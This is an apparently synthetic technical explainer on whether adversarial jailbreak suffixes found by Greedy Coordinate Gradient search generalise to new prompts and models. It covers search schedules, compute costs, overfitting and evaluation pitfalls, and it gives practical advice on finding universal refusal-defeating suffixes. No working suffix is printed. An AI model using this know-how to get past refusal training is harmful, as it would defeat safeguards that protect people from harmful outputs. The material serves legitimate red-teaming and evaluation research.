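# Do adversarial trigger strings work on prompts they were not optimised on?

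## What a trigger is, and what it means for one to generalise

An adversarial trigger is a short, fixed string of text that changes what a language model does when someone adds it to the model's input. An automated search finds the string, which usually looks like nonsense. The best-known triggers make a chat model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers call the string a suffix when it comes at the end of the input, as it does in most recent work. The search runs on a few requests, often 25 or fewer, and papers commonly describe the resulting string as universal, meaning that it also works on requests not used in the search.

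The idea came from image recognition. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding a single faint pattern to photographs could make an image classifier mislabel most of them. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended this to text, using strings of a few words to push classifiers, question-answering systems and the text generator GPT-2 towards an output the attacker chose. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) then found suffixes that got chat models to answer requests they had been trained to refuse. Its search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), underlies most later studies of triggers.

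### How a string can undo a refusal

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a sequence. To write a reply, it picks one token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. A chat model's input follows a template that starts with a system prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's message and then a marker that opens the reply. The attacker controls only the user's message, and a suffix goes at the end of that message.

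A model trained only on internet text has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add one by training it further, either on example conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests (alignment by fine-tuning) or on people's preferences between alternative replies (alignment by preference optimisation). *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), which uses these terms, found models trained on preferences much harder to attack. Both methods shift probabilities so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal become much more likely than those that open a compliant answer. A string that shifts the probabilities back can therefore prevent the refusal.

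The search looks for such a string. Zou and colleagues chose a compliant opening that repeats the request, of the form "Sure, here is [the thing requested]", and minimised this loss:

loss = −log p(compliant opening | request + suffix)

A low loss means that the model is likely to begin by agreeing, and a model that begins by agreeing tends to continue, though not always. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) needed a separate category for replies that open with agreement and then refuse. The loss is therefore used to guide the search, and a judge, which can be a rule, a classifier or a model, decides whether the attack worked by labelling the finished reply a success or a failure.

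A typical suffix is 20 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ such strings, far too many to try. GCG narrows the search with gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the loss. Computing them requires the model's internal parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, uses the term white-box access when the attacker has full knowledge of the system. Under black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send queries and read the replies. Grey-box access falls in between. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but most commercial models accept only queries, so an attacker might search on an open model and try the result on a closed one.

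### Hand-written jailbreaks and planted backdoors

Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's own user uses prompts to try to get around restrictions on the model's outputs. A trigger that defeats refusals is therefore a kind of jailbreak. Hand-written jailbreaks work through their meaning, by assigning the model a role, forbidding it to refuse, or putting the request into a cipher or a less common language. A person can read one and see why it might work equally well with a different request. Ben-Tov and colleagues call optimised suffixes "unintelligible and opaque", and a person cannot tell just from reading one whether it will work on the next request.

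In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the parameters so that a chosen pattern later sets off a chosen behaviour. Papers on backdoors also call this pattern a "trigger". The attacker can train the model to respond to the pattern across many inputs. Someone searching for an adversarial trigger has to take the model as it is, and can only find out by testing whether the string generalises.

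### Universality requires a population

Take one trigger t and one model M. For a prompt x, let s(x, t) equal 1 if the judge accepts the model's reply to x with t added, and 0 if it does not. The success rate on a set of prompts is the average of s over the set, or simply the number of successes divided by the number of prompts tested. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, define it in this way, and many papers abbreviate it to ASR, for attack success rate. Universality is the value that the average would take over an entire population of prompts D:

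U(t; M, D) = E[s(x, t)], for x drawn at random from D

This is the probability that the trigger works on a prompt drawn from D. We can estimate it by testing the trigger on a sample of new prompts.

The population is part of the definition, and it was there from the start. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote μ for the distribution of natural images, and called a perturbation v universal if it changed the classifier's label k with high probability over that distribution:

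P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from μ

Here δ is the share of images on which the attacker tolerates failure. Wallace and colleagues likewise minimised an expected loss over inputs from a stated data distribution. For photographs, a standard collection of 50,000 validation images could stand in for μ. There is no equally settled collection of harmful requests, and the choice of collection can decide the result. Suppose a trigger works on 80% of requests of one kind and 10% of another. On the same model, its universality is 45% if the population has equal numbers of each kind, and 73% if nine requests in ten are of the easier kind. A tester therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that a trigger is universal until someone names the population.

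In practice, "universal" can refer to very different populations. In *FlipJev* (2026), an attack on a model that makes decisions about documents, each "universal" suffix belongs to a single dataset, such as a collection of emails. Across nine datasets, the suffixes reversed the decision on 114 of 264 documents (43%) that were not used to find them. This shows that a suffix can work on new documents from its own dataset, but not whether the email suffix would work on the other eight datasets. Developers use the word for both hand-written and automated attacks. In its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), OpenAI asked for one universal prompt that would get answers to all ten questions in a set on biological and chemical safety. The set in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had five questions. Anthropic's draft scale for grading the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks defines universality as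 the number of distinct offensive tasks on which one technique works, and gives a score of zero to a technique that works on only a single vulnerability.

A study can also name more than one population and report on each. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), one experiment ran the search on five prompts from each of four categories, then tested the suffix on new prompts from those categories and on prompts from four other categories. Because it tested the two sets separately, the experiment could show that the suffix carried over to new categories, although search prompts generally scored higher than test prompts.

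Universality is also a matter of degree. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran GCG 1,200 times on the small open model Gemma2-2B, each time on a single harmful instruction, and tested the resulting suffixes on 741 instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%. This is surprisingly general for suffixes optimised on only one instruction each, but far from working on every prompt.

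### Lift and the generalisation gap

A raw success rate can credit a trigger with replies that the model would have given anyway. The remedy is to run the same prompts without the trigger and subtract:

lift = success rate with the trigger − success rate without it

Meade and colleagues report this difference as ΔASR. It is necessary because models differ in how often they give harmful replies with no trigger at all. The open model Koala-7B did so for 32% of the instructions they took from AdvBench, a widely used collection that Zou and colleagues compiled, while Llama2-7B-Chat never did. A success rate of 40% with a trigger would therefore mean a lift of 8 percentage points on Koala and 40 on Llama. Meade and colleagues set negative values to zero, so ΔASR can't show when a trigger makes a model more cautious. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, makes the same comparison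 from the defender's side. Its "Resilience Gap" is the share of acceptable replies without an attack minus the share under attack, with the same evaluators for both.

Lift isolates the effect of the trigger on a given set of prompts. How much of that effect depends on having searched on those very prompts is a separate matter, and answering it takes two sets. Search prompts are those on which the search optimises the trigger (many papers call them training prompts). Held-out prompts serve neither to find the trigger nor to choose it, and the tester uses them once, on the final string. The generalisation gap is the difference:

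generalisation gap = success rate on search prompts − success rate on held-out prompts

Validation prompts, which are used to pick the best of several candidate triggers, should not be counted on either side of this subtraction, because that choice favours strings that happen to do well on them.

Zou and colleagues searched for a suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 88% of the search prompts and 84% of the held-out ones, a gap of 4 points. Each search prompt accounts for 4 points, so the gap is equivalent to a different result on one of them. The gap should be reported alongside the held-out rate, because a weak trigger can also have a small gap. GBDA, an older search method that they ran for comparison on the open model Vicuna-7B, produced a nearly useless trigger with a negative gap, succeeding on 4% of the search prompts and 6%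 of the held-out ones.

### New prompts and new models

All of the above concerns one model. Cross-model transfer means that a trigger works on a model the search did not use. The search runs on the source model, and the trigger is tested on the target model. Prompts and models can each be seen or unseen during the search, which gives four possible tests.

| | Seen prompts (search prompts) | Unseen prompts (held-out prompts) |
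|---|---|---|
| Seen model (source model) | Whether the search worked at all | Universality on the source model; with the result on search prompts, it gives the generalisation gap |
| Unseen model (target model) | Cross-model transfer, for requests that the search already covered | Universality on the target model: new requests and a new model at once |

The literature does not always distinguish generalisation across prompts from generalisation across models. Vassilev and colleagues do, reserving "universal" for attacks that work on a range of queries and "transferable" for those that work beyond the model on which the attacker found them. Ball and colleagues call the two intra-model and inter-model transfer. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their perturbations "doubly universal" because they worked across both images and networks, and the title of the paper by Meade and colleagues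 denies that triggers are universal, meaning that they do not reliably transfer between models. A reader who knew only that title could easily miss the paper's finding that most triggers found on models aligned by fine-tuning did generalise to new instructions, from five different collections.

Success in one of the four tests does not imply success in another. When Meade and colleagues repeated searches on Vicuna and Guanaco models and tested the triggers on other open models with the same prompts, the average lift was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β. Triggers can do poorly even on the easiest test. Three that they optimised directly on Llama2-13B-Chat gave an average lift of only 4 points on that model. Failure in one test does not reliably predict failure in another either. Ball and colleagues observed suffixes that failed on the single prompt they were optimised on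 but worked on other prompts for the same model.

A higher success rate on the source model also does not guarantee better transfer. Among the image networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, the perturbation computed for ResNet-152 fooled that network on 84.0% of unseen images, but no other network on more than 50.5%. The perturbation for VGG-19 fooled its own network on only 77.8%, but every other network on at least 53.6%. Transfer can also differ by direction. Ball and colleagues found that suffixes from Llama 3.2 transferred better to the less strictly aligned Qwen than suffixes from Qwen did to Llama 3.2. A transfer rate therefore applies to a specific source and target, and a high rate for one pair is weak evidence about another.

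### Why it matters whether a trigger generalises

The four tests correspond to attackers in different positions. An attacker with the target model's parameters and a single request needs only a trigger that works on that request. Another request may require a new search, with the same access, skill and hardware. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours per search. If a trigger works only on the prompts used in its search, every attacker may have to run a new search for other requests, and anyone who receives a copy of the trigger can use it only for the requests it already covers.

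A trigger with high universality removes most of that effort. Wallace and colleagues pointed out that its user needs no access to the model's internals at the time of the attack, and that the finder can distribute the string for anyone to use. If the trigger also transfers to other models, the finder doesn't need access to the target's parameters either. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently yields harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project would require, rather than a single toxic reply. Anthropic similarly says in its severity scale that a technique that generalises does "far more damage" than one that works once. Rewards reflect this difference. OpenAI has doubled its payment for a universal jailbreak against its biosafety questions to $50,000, and leaves awards for partial successes to its discretion.

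Once a fixed trigger string circulates widely, developers can recognise and block it. Meade and colleagues gave this as a reason for caution about results on commercial models, whose owners may have patched them against known triggers without announcing it. If a trigger fails on such a model today, it may have failed to generalise, or it may have worked until the developer blocked it.

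## How a search on a few prompts is widened to many

Most studies of triggers widen the search by running GCG on several prompts, all together or one after another. The published method has one version for a single prompt and another for a set of prompts, and the two differ in only a few operations.

### The search on one prompt

Zou and colleagues aimed the loss at a compliant opening instead of a complete harmful answer for two reasons. A request has many possible answers, and the model may be more likely to give one that the attacker did not write down. A complete answer also fits only one request, whereas an affirmative opening can take the same form for all of them. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, because a suffix such as "Nevermind, tell me a joke" could produce "Sure" by changing the subject. The target opening also repeats the request, so a suffix that makes the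 model drop the request still has a high loss.

The search starts from a placeholder string, such as a row of exclamation marks. With the paper's settings (a suffix of 20 tokens, 256 shortlisted tokens per position and 512 candidates), each step runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix. This gives an estimate of how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
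2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most favourable estimates. Over 20 positions, this makes 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, apply each one separately to the current suffix, and run the model on the 512 results to get their exact losses.
4. Keep the candidate with the lowest exact loss as the new suffix.

The gradient takes little compute, but it gives a linear approximation, which can be inaccurate for a change as large as replacing one token with another. Exact scoring removes swaps that look good only in the approximation. The random draw covers all 20 positions, which also matters. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. With the same number of candidates per step, its trigger for Llama-2-7B-Chat worked on 36% of the 25 search prompts, compared with 88% for GCG.

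The published algorithm compares the 512 candidates with one another, but not with the suffix they came from. If all of them are worse than that suffix, the best of them still replaces it, so the loss can rise from one step to the next. This is a good reason to keep the trigger from the step with the lowest loss, as Meade and colleagues did, rather than the last one.

### Adding prompts one at a time

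The universal version uses one suffix for all prompts, while each prompt keeps its own compliant opening. With m prompts in play, the search minimises the sum of their losses:

total loss(t) = L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₘ(t)

Here t is the suffix, and Lⱼ(t) is the loss on prompt j with t added. The gradients used to produce the shortlist are also summed over the prompts, and both sums can run over several models as well. Before summing the gradients, Zou and colleagues clip each prompt's gradient to unit norm (a length of 1). Otherwise, a prompt whose loss changes sharply with every token change could fill the shortlist with tokens that lower only its own loss. The losses are not clipped, so such a prompt can still determine which candidate wins. Some implementations average the losses instead of summing them. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* that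 this doesn't change which candidate wins, since it divides every total by the same number.

The search begins with only the first prompt active. After each swap, the program checks whether the suffix works on every active prompt and, if it does, adds the next prompt to the sum. Prompt 25 therefore has no influence until the suffix works on all 24 prompts before it.

An invented example shows what the sum does. The search covers three prompts, A, B and C, and can make one of three swaps to the current suffix.

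| Suffix | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C | Total, A only | Total, A and B | Total, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| Swap 1 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.5 | **0.6** | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Swap 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.0 | **2.2** | 4.8 |
| Swap 3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 | **3.8** |

While A is the only active prompt, the search picks swap 1. Its loss of 0.6 means the model gives A's compliant opening with a probability of about 55%. On B, the same swap has a loss of 2.9, a probability of under 6%, which is worse than leaving the suffix alone. Once B is active, the search picks swap 2, because its loss is 0.4 higher than swap 1's on A but 1.7 lower on B. With all three prompts active, the search picks swap 3, although it isn't the best choice for either A or B alone.

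An incremental search would not usually make this comparison three times. It would accept swap 1 while optimising on A alone, so the suffix would already contain that swap when B was added. Later swaps can undo the damage if the search finds them.

Despite this, Zou and colleagues found that adding prompts one at a time gave better results than optimising all of them from the start, though they give no figures for this where they describe the method. A plausible explanation is that when the suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks, few single swaps help 25 prompts at once, whereas a suffix that already works on one prompt may be closer to working on the next.

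### What the extra prompts cost

Every candidate needs a separate run of the model for every active prompt. With 512 candidates, 25 prompts and 500 steps, the number of evaluations is:

512 × 25 × 500 = 6,400,000

This assumes all 25 prompts are active throughout. The table compares four schedules with the same number of candidates and steps. The batch size of 5 and the steady pace of one new prompt every 20 steps are illustrative assumptions.

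| Schedule | Prompts scored per step | Candidate evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt only | 1 | 256,000 |
| A fresh batch of 5 at each step | 5 | 1,280,000 |
| One new prompt every 20 steps | 1, rising to 25 | 3,328,000 |
| All 25 from the start | 25 | 6,400,000 |

The compute an incremental search needs depends on its progress. If the suffix quickly works on the early prompts, nearly all 25 are active for most of the run and the total approaches 6.4 million. If the search gets stuck on the third prompt, the run takes much less compute, but the trigger is optimised on only three prompts.

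Measured times follow the same pattern. *Semantic-guided Prompt Organization for Universal Goal Hijacking against LLMs* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the time taken by each part of a step in a similar search, with 128 candidates and a 128-token suffix. One step took about 4.6 seconds with one active prompt and 191 seconds with 50. Computing gradients took only 16 times as long, while scoring candidates and checking for success each took about 50 times as long and together made up 96% of the total. At that rate, 1,000 steps with 50 prompts would take more than two days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

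Ben-Tov and colleagues say that a search across n instructions takes as much compute as n separate searches on one instruction each. Figures in *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) support this. Its GCG runs on 25 prompts, with a 10-token suffix and early stopping, took 4 to 6 A100-hours per model. Searching separately on each of 100 prompts took 18 to 24 hours per model, or 4.5 to 6 hours per 25 prompts.

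Even a larger search budget can be too small. Meade and colleagues allowed 24 hours, but two of their three triggers for Llama2-13B-Chat did not produce a harmful reply to any of the 25 search prompts. If a trigger like that fails on new prompts, this is not evidence of a generalisation gap, because it did not work on the search prompts either.

### All prompts at once

To save compute, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis departed from the original schedule and optimised for all 25 prompts simultaneously, averaging gradients and losses. This schedule uses the most compute per step, so it can save compute overall only if it needs fewer steps. Its clearer advantage is that every prompt influences the search from the first swap and researchers don't have to choose an order. The method also works for aims other than defeating refusals. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* trained suffixes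 across many prompts at once to make models answer in German.

Huang and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the two schedules. They tested goal hijacking, in which a suffix added to a harmless question makes the model reply with an exact sentence chosen by the attacker. Their method, POUGH, adds search prompts one at a time, up to 50. The baseline, a variant of GCG with momentum (which carries over information from earlier steps), used all 50 throughout. On 1,000 held-out prompts, POUGH's triggers for Llama-2 succeeded 90.94% of the time on average, compared with 83.84% for the baseline's. POUGH needed about 13% as much work as the baseline, counting each active prompt at each step as one unit.

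Each average covers ten target sentences, and the baseline did better on seven of them. But on one sentence the baseline scored only 4.3%, against 93.5% for POUGH. Without that sentence, the baseline would average about 93% and POUGH about 91%. Adding prompts gradually seems to have protected against a failed search, but not to have produced better triggers when both searches worked.

The saving in computation is more consistent, since POUGH needed less on all ten sentences. Some of the saving may come from the stopping rule. POUGH stopped once its trigger passed 80% success on the full set of search prompts, while the baseline ran for all 1,000 steps on nine of the ten sentences. The two methods also differ in their use of momentum, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the schedule. Still, it supports Zou and colleagues' finding more on computation and reliability than on the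 quality of the final trigger.

### Averaging over batches

Another option is to draw a small batch of prompts at each step and compute the gradient and losses on that batch alone. Wallace and colleagues searched for the first text triggers this way. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples, scored the possible replacements on the same batch, and then moved on to the next batch. The amount of computation per step depends on the size of the batch, not the whole collection, so they could use 2,000 examples in the search for triggers against question-answering models.

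Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, similarly used 16 of their 136 system prompts at each of 250 steps when searching for a suffix that makes a model reveal its system prompt. Each candidate suffix therefore needed 16 evaluations instead of 136, and each system prompt was used about 29 times on average.

The drawback of using batches is noise, because a swap that helps on one batch may do harm on the next, as swap 1 helped A and hurt B in the example above. With only 25 prompts, a batch large enough to avoid this saves little computation, but batches may be the only practical way to use hundreds or thousands of prompts.

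### Choosing representative prompts first

A tester can also choose the prompts carefully before the search begins. Huang and colleagues started from a pool of 1,000 harmless prompts and selected 50 that differed as much as possible in meaning. They measured similarity by comparing the model's internal representations of the prompts. Because checking every possible set of 50 would have been far too slow, they started with the least similar pair and repeatedly added the prompt with the lowest average similarity to those already chosen.

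For one target sentence, they compared this selection with several others, testing each trigger on the same number of new prompts:

| Search prompts | Success on 1,000 held-out prompts |
|---|---|
| 50 selected for diversity | 92.6% |
| 50 drawn at random, five times | 80.0% to 90.1% (average 84.3%) |
| 50 selected from the pool for low diversity | 82.8% |
| 50 near-identical prompts, written for the purpose | 5% |

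Selecting for diversity gave the best result, but that result came from a single search, and the best random draw came within 2.5 points of it. Selecting for low diversity gave a result within the range of the random draws, presumably because any 50 prompts from such a varied pool are still fairly varied. Results dropped sharply only when the prompts were near-identical, all versions of one request for health advice. A random draw is therefore a reasonable choice for a tester with a varied pool, though careful selection may add a few points. Selection could matter much more if the pool is full of near-duplicates.

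The same experiment gives weaker evidence on how many prompts to use. Searches on 10, 20, 30 and 40 prompts gave rates of 46.4%, 87.0%, 76.1% and 78.3%. Ten prompts were clearly too few for this sentence. From 20 prompts up, the rate falls and then rises, and the differences (up to 10.9 points) are about as large as those among the five random draws of 50 (up to 10.1 points).

### Searching on one prompt and hoping

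The approach that takes the least compute is to search on a single prompt and reuse the suffix on others. Ben-Tov and colleagues' 1,200 searches on Gemma2-2B showed that some suffixes found this way do generalise. Wang and Qi took 100 suffixes, each found by running plain GCG on one harmful question, and tested them on 100 other questions. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, 9 of the 100 suffixes succeeded on more than 80% of the new questions. The test prompts also told the model to start its response with "Sure", so the suffixes do not account for all of this success.

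One search on 25 prompts takes about as much compute as 25 searches on one prompt each. If each single-prompt search had an independent 9% chance of producing a suffix that works on many prompts, the chance of finding at least one would be about 91%. The attacker would then have to identify it by testing all 25 suffixes on a set of validation prompts. With 100 validation prompts, this would add only 2,500 replies, compared with millions of candidate evaluations in the searches. Optimising on one prompt and hoping the suffix transfers is therefore more reasonable when the attacker can run many searches and has a way to choose among the results.

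Whether a search on a few prompts is enough depends heavily on the behaviour. When Huang and colleagues searched on single prompts for a suffix that would force an exact sentence, 50 attempts gave an average success rate of 0.6% on new prompts. Suffixes that make a model agree to a request transfer better, perhaps partly because the model can word its answer in many ways. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers that made GPT-2 produce racist text, and got similar results whether or not the search included the user's text. GPT-2 had no refusal training for the triggers to overcome.

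### How widening goes wrong

Under the original rule, a single prompt can stop the search from widening. If the suffix never works on the seventh prompt, the eighth is never added, and the search spends its remaining steps on seven prompts. A paper may still describe the result as a trigger optimised on 25 prompts, so anyone who reports an incremental search should say how many were active at the end. The search can also stall if the check wrongly counts a success as a failure. Implementations use different checks. Ho and colleagues, who used GCG to make models follow a document that contradicts what they have learned, added the next document when the first token of the desired answer was the model's top prediction for every active one. They used this quick check only to decide when to add documents, and judged success in the final test by reading the whole answer.

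Huang and colleagues loosened the rule to guard against overfitting, requiring success on only 80% of the active prompts. With ten prompts active, a single failure no longer delays the prompts still waiting to be added. Removing a prompt that keeps failing would also end the delay, but it makes the search set easier and so inflates the success rate on search prompts. Optimising all prompts at once avoids the delay, but a prompt that keeps failing can still harm the search. Its loss may fall from 6 to 4 without the model ever complying, and that counts as much in the summed loss as a fall of the same size that turns a refusal into an answer.

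Early prompts also shape the trigger more than late ones. If a new prompt is added every 20 swaps, the first influences all 500 swaps and the twenty-fifth only the last 20. Huang and colleagues normally began with the prompts closest in meaning to the target sentence. Reversing this order made the search faster but usually lowered the success rate by about 10%. A result from a single order is therefore weak evidence about a set of prompts, and repeating the search with the prompts shuffled would show how much the result depends on their order.

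Adding prompts during the search also makes it harder to choose the final trigger. The lowest total loss may well come from an early step, when the sum included only one or two prompts. Averaging the loss over the prompts does not fully solve this, because the early average covers only prompts on which the suffix already worked. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring the loss on the same eight search passages every 25 steps and keeping the suffix with the lowest loss.

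Similar prompts add computation to a search without broadening it. In a search with 512 candidates, each additional prompt adds 512 evaluations to every remaining step, whether or not it differs from the others. Near-duplicates can also make an incremental search seem more successful than it is, since a suffix that works on one is likely to work on the next, and the count of solved prompts rises quickly. AdvBench carries this risk because, as Meade and colleagues noted, 25 of its instructions contain the same word for a weapon. They drew their search prompts from a smaller subset chosen for variety, whereas Dotsinski and Eustratiadis took the first 25 in the file.

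## How a trigger overfits, and how to notice it

A search overfits when it keeps improving its own score without doing better on new cases. A trigger can depend too closely on the wording of the search prompts or on peculiarities of the source model. The search also minimises the loss on an affirmative opening as a stand-in for the whole answer the attacker wants, so a trigger can reach a low loss without producing that answer. Detecting each problem requires a different comparison.

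| What the trigger overfits | What to compare | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| The search prompts | Success on search prompts and on held-out prompts, with the same model and judge | A large generalisation gap |
| The source model | Success on the source model and on other models, with the same unseen prompts, at several points in the run | Success on other models falls while success on the source model holds steady or rises |
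| The stand-in objective | The loss or the opening words, and the judge's verdict on the whole reply, for the same prompts and model | The loss falls and the replies open with agreement, but the judge's success rate does not rise |

These differences can also have causes other than overfitting. The held-out prompts may be harder than the search prompts. A tester can check this with an older trigger that was optimised on neither set. If it also scores 10 points lower on the held-out prompts, a 10-point gap for the new trigger is not evidence of overfitting. A target model may also refuse more firmly than the source model from the start, so a low transfer rate at the end of a run is weak evidence of overfitting. A transfer rate that rises and then falls during the run is better evidence, because the target model and the prompts stay the same throughout.

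### The wording of the search prompts

A token may lower the loss because it makes the model more compliant in general, or because it happens to combine well with words that the search prompts share. The loss on those prompts does not distinguish the two. For example, Huang and colleagues ran a search on 50 near-identical requests, and the resulting trigger worked on only 5% of varied new prompts.

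Such accidents can happen more easily with longer triggers. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) reports tests of a universal suffix on a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to resist instructions hidden in the text it processes. Lengthening the suffix from 20 tokens to 25 and 30 reduced success on held-out prompts to 64.1% and 45.5%, and the paper suggests overfitting as the reason. But a longer suffix may also be harder to optimise, which would reduce success on the search prompts too. Comparing success rates on the search and held-out prompts at each length would distinguish the two explanations.

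If a suffix mainly fitted the prompt it was optimised on, it should work much better on similar prompts than on dissimilar ones. Ball and colleagues tested this on four models, using 990,000 combinations of original prompt, suffix and new prompt for each. Similarity in meaning raised the chance of success on all four models, but it accounted for less than 5% of the variation in outcomes. Each suffix was optimised on a single prompt, where overfitting should be worst, so this is fairly strong evidence that most suffixes do not depend closely on the original prompt's topic. It is weaker evidence about exact wording, because a measure of meaning largely ignores wording.

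### The source model

Zou and colleagues tracked one search that ran on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models at once. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and the suffix's success rate on black-box models rose. In the second half, the loss kept falling slowly, but the success rate on black-box models declined. They described this as a sign of potential overfitting, and noted that running the search for as many as 500 steps can fit the suffix to the source models and make it transfer less well. Their main transfer results still use the suffix with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so some of their searches may have found and discarded a suffix that transferred better.

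The decline alone doesn't show that overfitting to the source models caused it. The transfer tests used new requests as well as new models, and a suffix that had overfitted the 25 search prompts would also do worse on new requests. Overfitting to the prompts is less likely because the generalisation gap in the single-model searches was at most 4 points even after 500 steps, but those were separate searches. A firmer diagnosis would require measuring the success rate on the source models, with unseen prompts, at each stage of the same run. One curve from one run also can't show how often the decline occurs or at which step to expect it.

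### An affirmative opening without compliance

A search can reach its objective while the attack fails, because the loss covers only the opening of the reply. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* tested a universal suffix on the 22 prompts used in the search and scored the same replies in two ways. A check for refusal phrases counted 21 successes, but the HarmBench judge, a model that reads the reply for harmful content, counted 10. Two more runs of the same design gave 22 against 10 and 19 against 8. A failure to generalise to new requests cannot explain the difference, since the suffix was tested on the prompts it was optimised on. Some of the difference may reflect the limits of small models, which can agree to a request but be unable to carry it out.

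An automated judge, like a phrase check, can count a failed attack as a success. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) proposed a defence against transferred triggers in *AnchorRep*, and read every reply from a defended model that their judge had marked as a success. Some replies opened in a compliant tone and then turned to refusal or safety advice. One promised a guide to a harmful activity but gave only advice against it. Others were fluent nonsense that treated words from the suffix as product names. A tester who suspects this kind of overfitting should read a sample of the replies marked as successes in full.

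The loss can also be low when the model refuses from the first word. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found that suffixes with a low loss that still failed tended to have a much higher loss on the first token of the target opening than on later ones. The cause lies in how the search computes the loss. It scores each token of the opening as if the model had already produced all the earlier ones, so the later tokens can look very likely even if the model would never get that far. An invented example with a 20-token opening shows the effect:

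| | Loss on first token | Loss on each of the other 19 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix A | 2.30 (probability 10%) | 0.01 (99%) | 2.49 |
| Suffix B | 0.10 (90%) | 0.15 (86%) | 2.95 |

The search ranks suffix A above suffix B. But if the model always picks the most likely token, suffix B produces the whole compliant opening, while suffix A produces a refusal whenever a refusing word has a probability above 10%.

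The loss also leaves out some useful effects. When Ben-Tov and colleagues started the model's reply with the affirmative opening, many suffixes still succeeded more often than a meaningless filler string. Those suffixes affect whether the model keeps complying after it has agreed, and two suffixes with the same loss on the opening may differ greatly in how much they do this.

### Do low-loss triggers generalise worse?

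If searches overfit, the suffixes with the lowest loss might do worse on new prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this with 15 suffixes, each optimised for one prompt, with final losses from 0.25 to 2.59. The suffixes came from five source models. They tried each one on 29 prompts it was not optimised for, with Mistral-7B as the target model. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Suffixes | Number of suffixes | Successes | Success rate |
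|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of 1.5 or more | 3 | 62 of 87 | 71.3% |
| Lower loss | 12 | 161 of 348 | 46.3% |
| All | 15 | 223 of 435 | 51.3% |

They hypothesise that over-optimised suffixes fit the particular tokens of the source prompt, while less optimised ones have a broader effect that works across prompts. The data fit this explanation, but fit several others about as well.

Chance is one possible explanation for the high-loss group's 25-point lead over the other twelve suffixes. The group has only three suffixes, and one, with a loss of 2.04, succeeded on 27 of the 29 prompts. The other two together succeeded on 35 of 58 attempts, or 60%. Suffixes differ widely even when the search method is the same. In Ball and colleagues' analysis, adding the identity of the prompts and suffixes raised the share of variation explained from under 5% to between 61% and 78%. With differences that large,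 a group of three could easily lead by 25 points for reasons unrelated to loss.

The source prompts may also explain both the high loss and the high success. When a model refuses a request very firmly, the loss can stay high even after many search steps, and a suffix that makes progress against that refusal may work well on easier requests. Differences between the source models also complicate the comparison, because a loss of 1.5 on one model is not equivalent to 1.5 on another. A low-loss suffix from a model other than Mistral may have overfitted that model instead of its prompt. Differences between the 29 target prompts cannot explain the result, because every suffix was tested on the same ones.

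A second experiment in the same paper avoids most of these problems by keeping the source prompts and the model fixed. Wertheizer and colleagues ran searches of different lengths on 10 source prompts with Mistral-7B and tested each resulting suffix on 8 other prompts, for a total of 80 tests per search length.

| Search steps | Average loss | Successes out of 80 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
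| 10 | 2.94 | 24 | 30.0% |
| 25 | 2.40 | 25 | 31.2% |
| 50 | 1.88 | 26 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 28 | 35.0% |
| 200 | 1.38 | 27 | 33.8% |
| 500 | 1.06 | 29 | 36.2% |

Success rose slightly as the search continued, whereas it should have fallen if over-optimisation harmed generalisation. The five extra successes in 80 could be chance, but this is better evidence than the comparison of 15 suffixes. According to the paper's main text, success also varies little with loss, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 71% and 46%.

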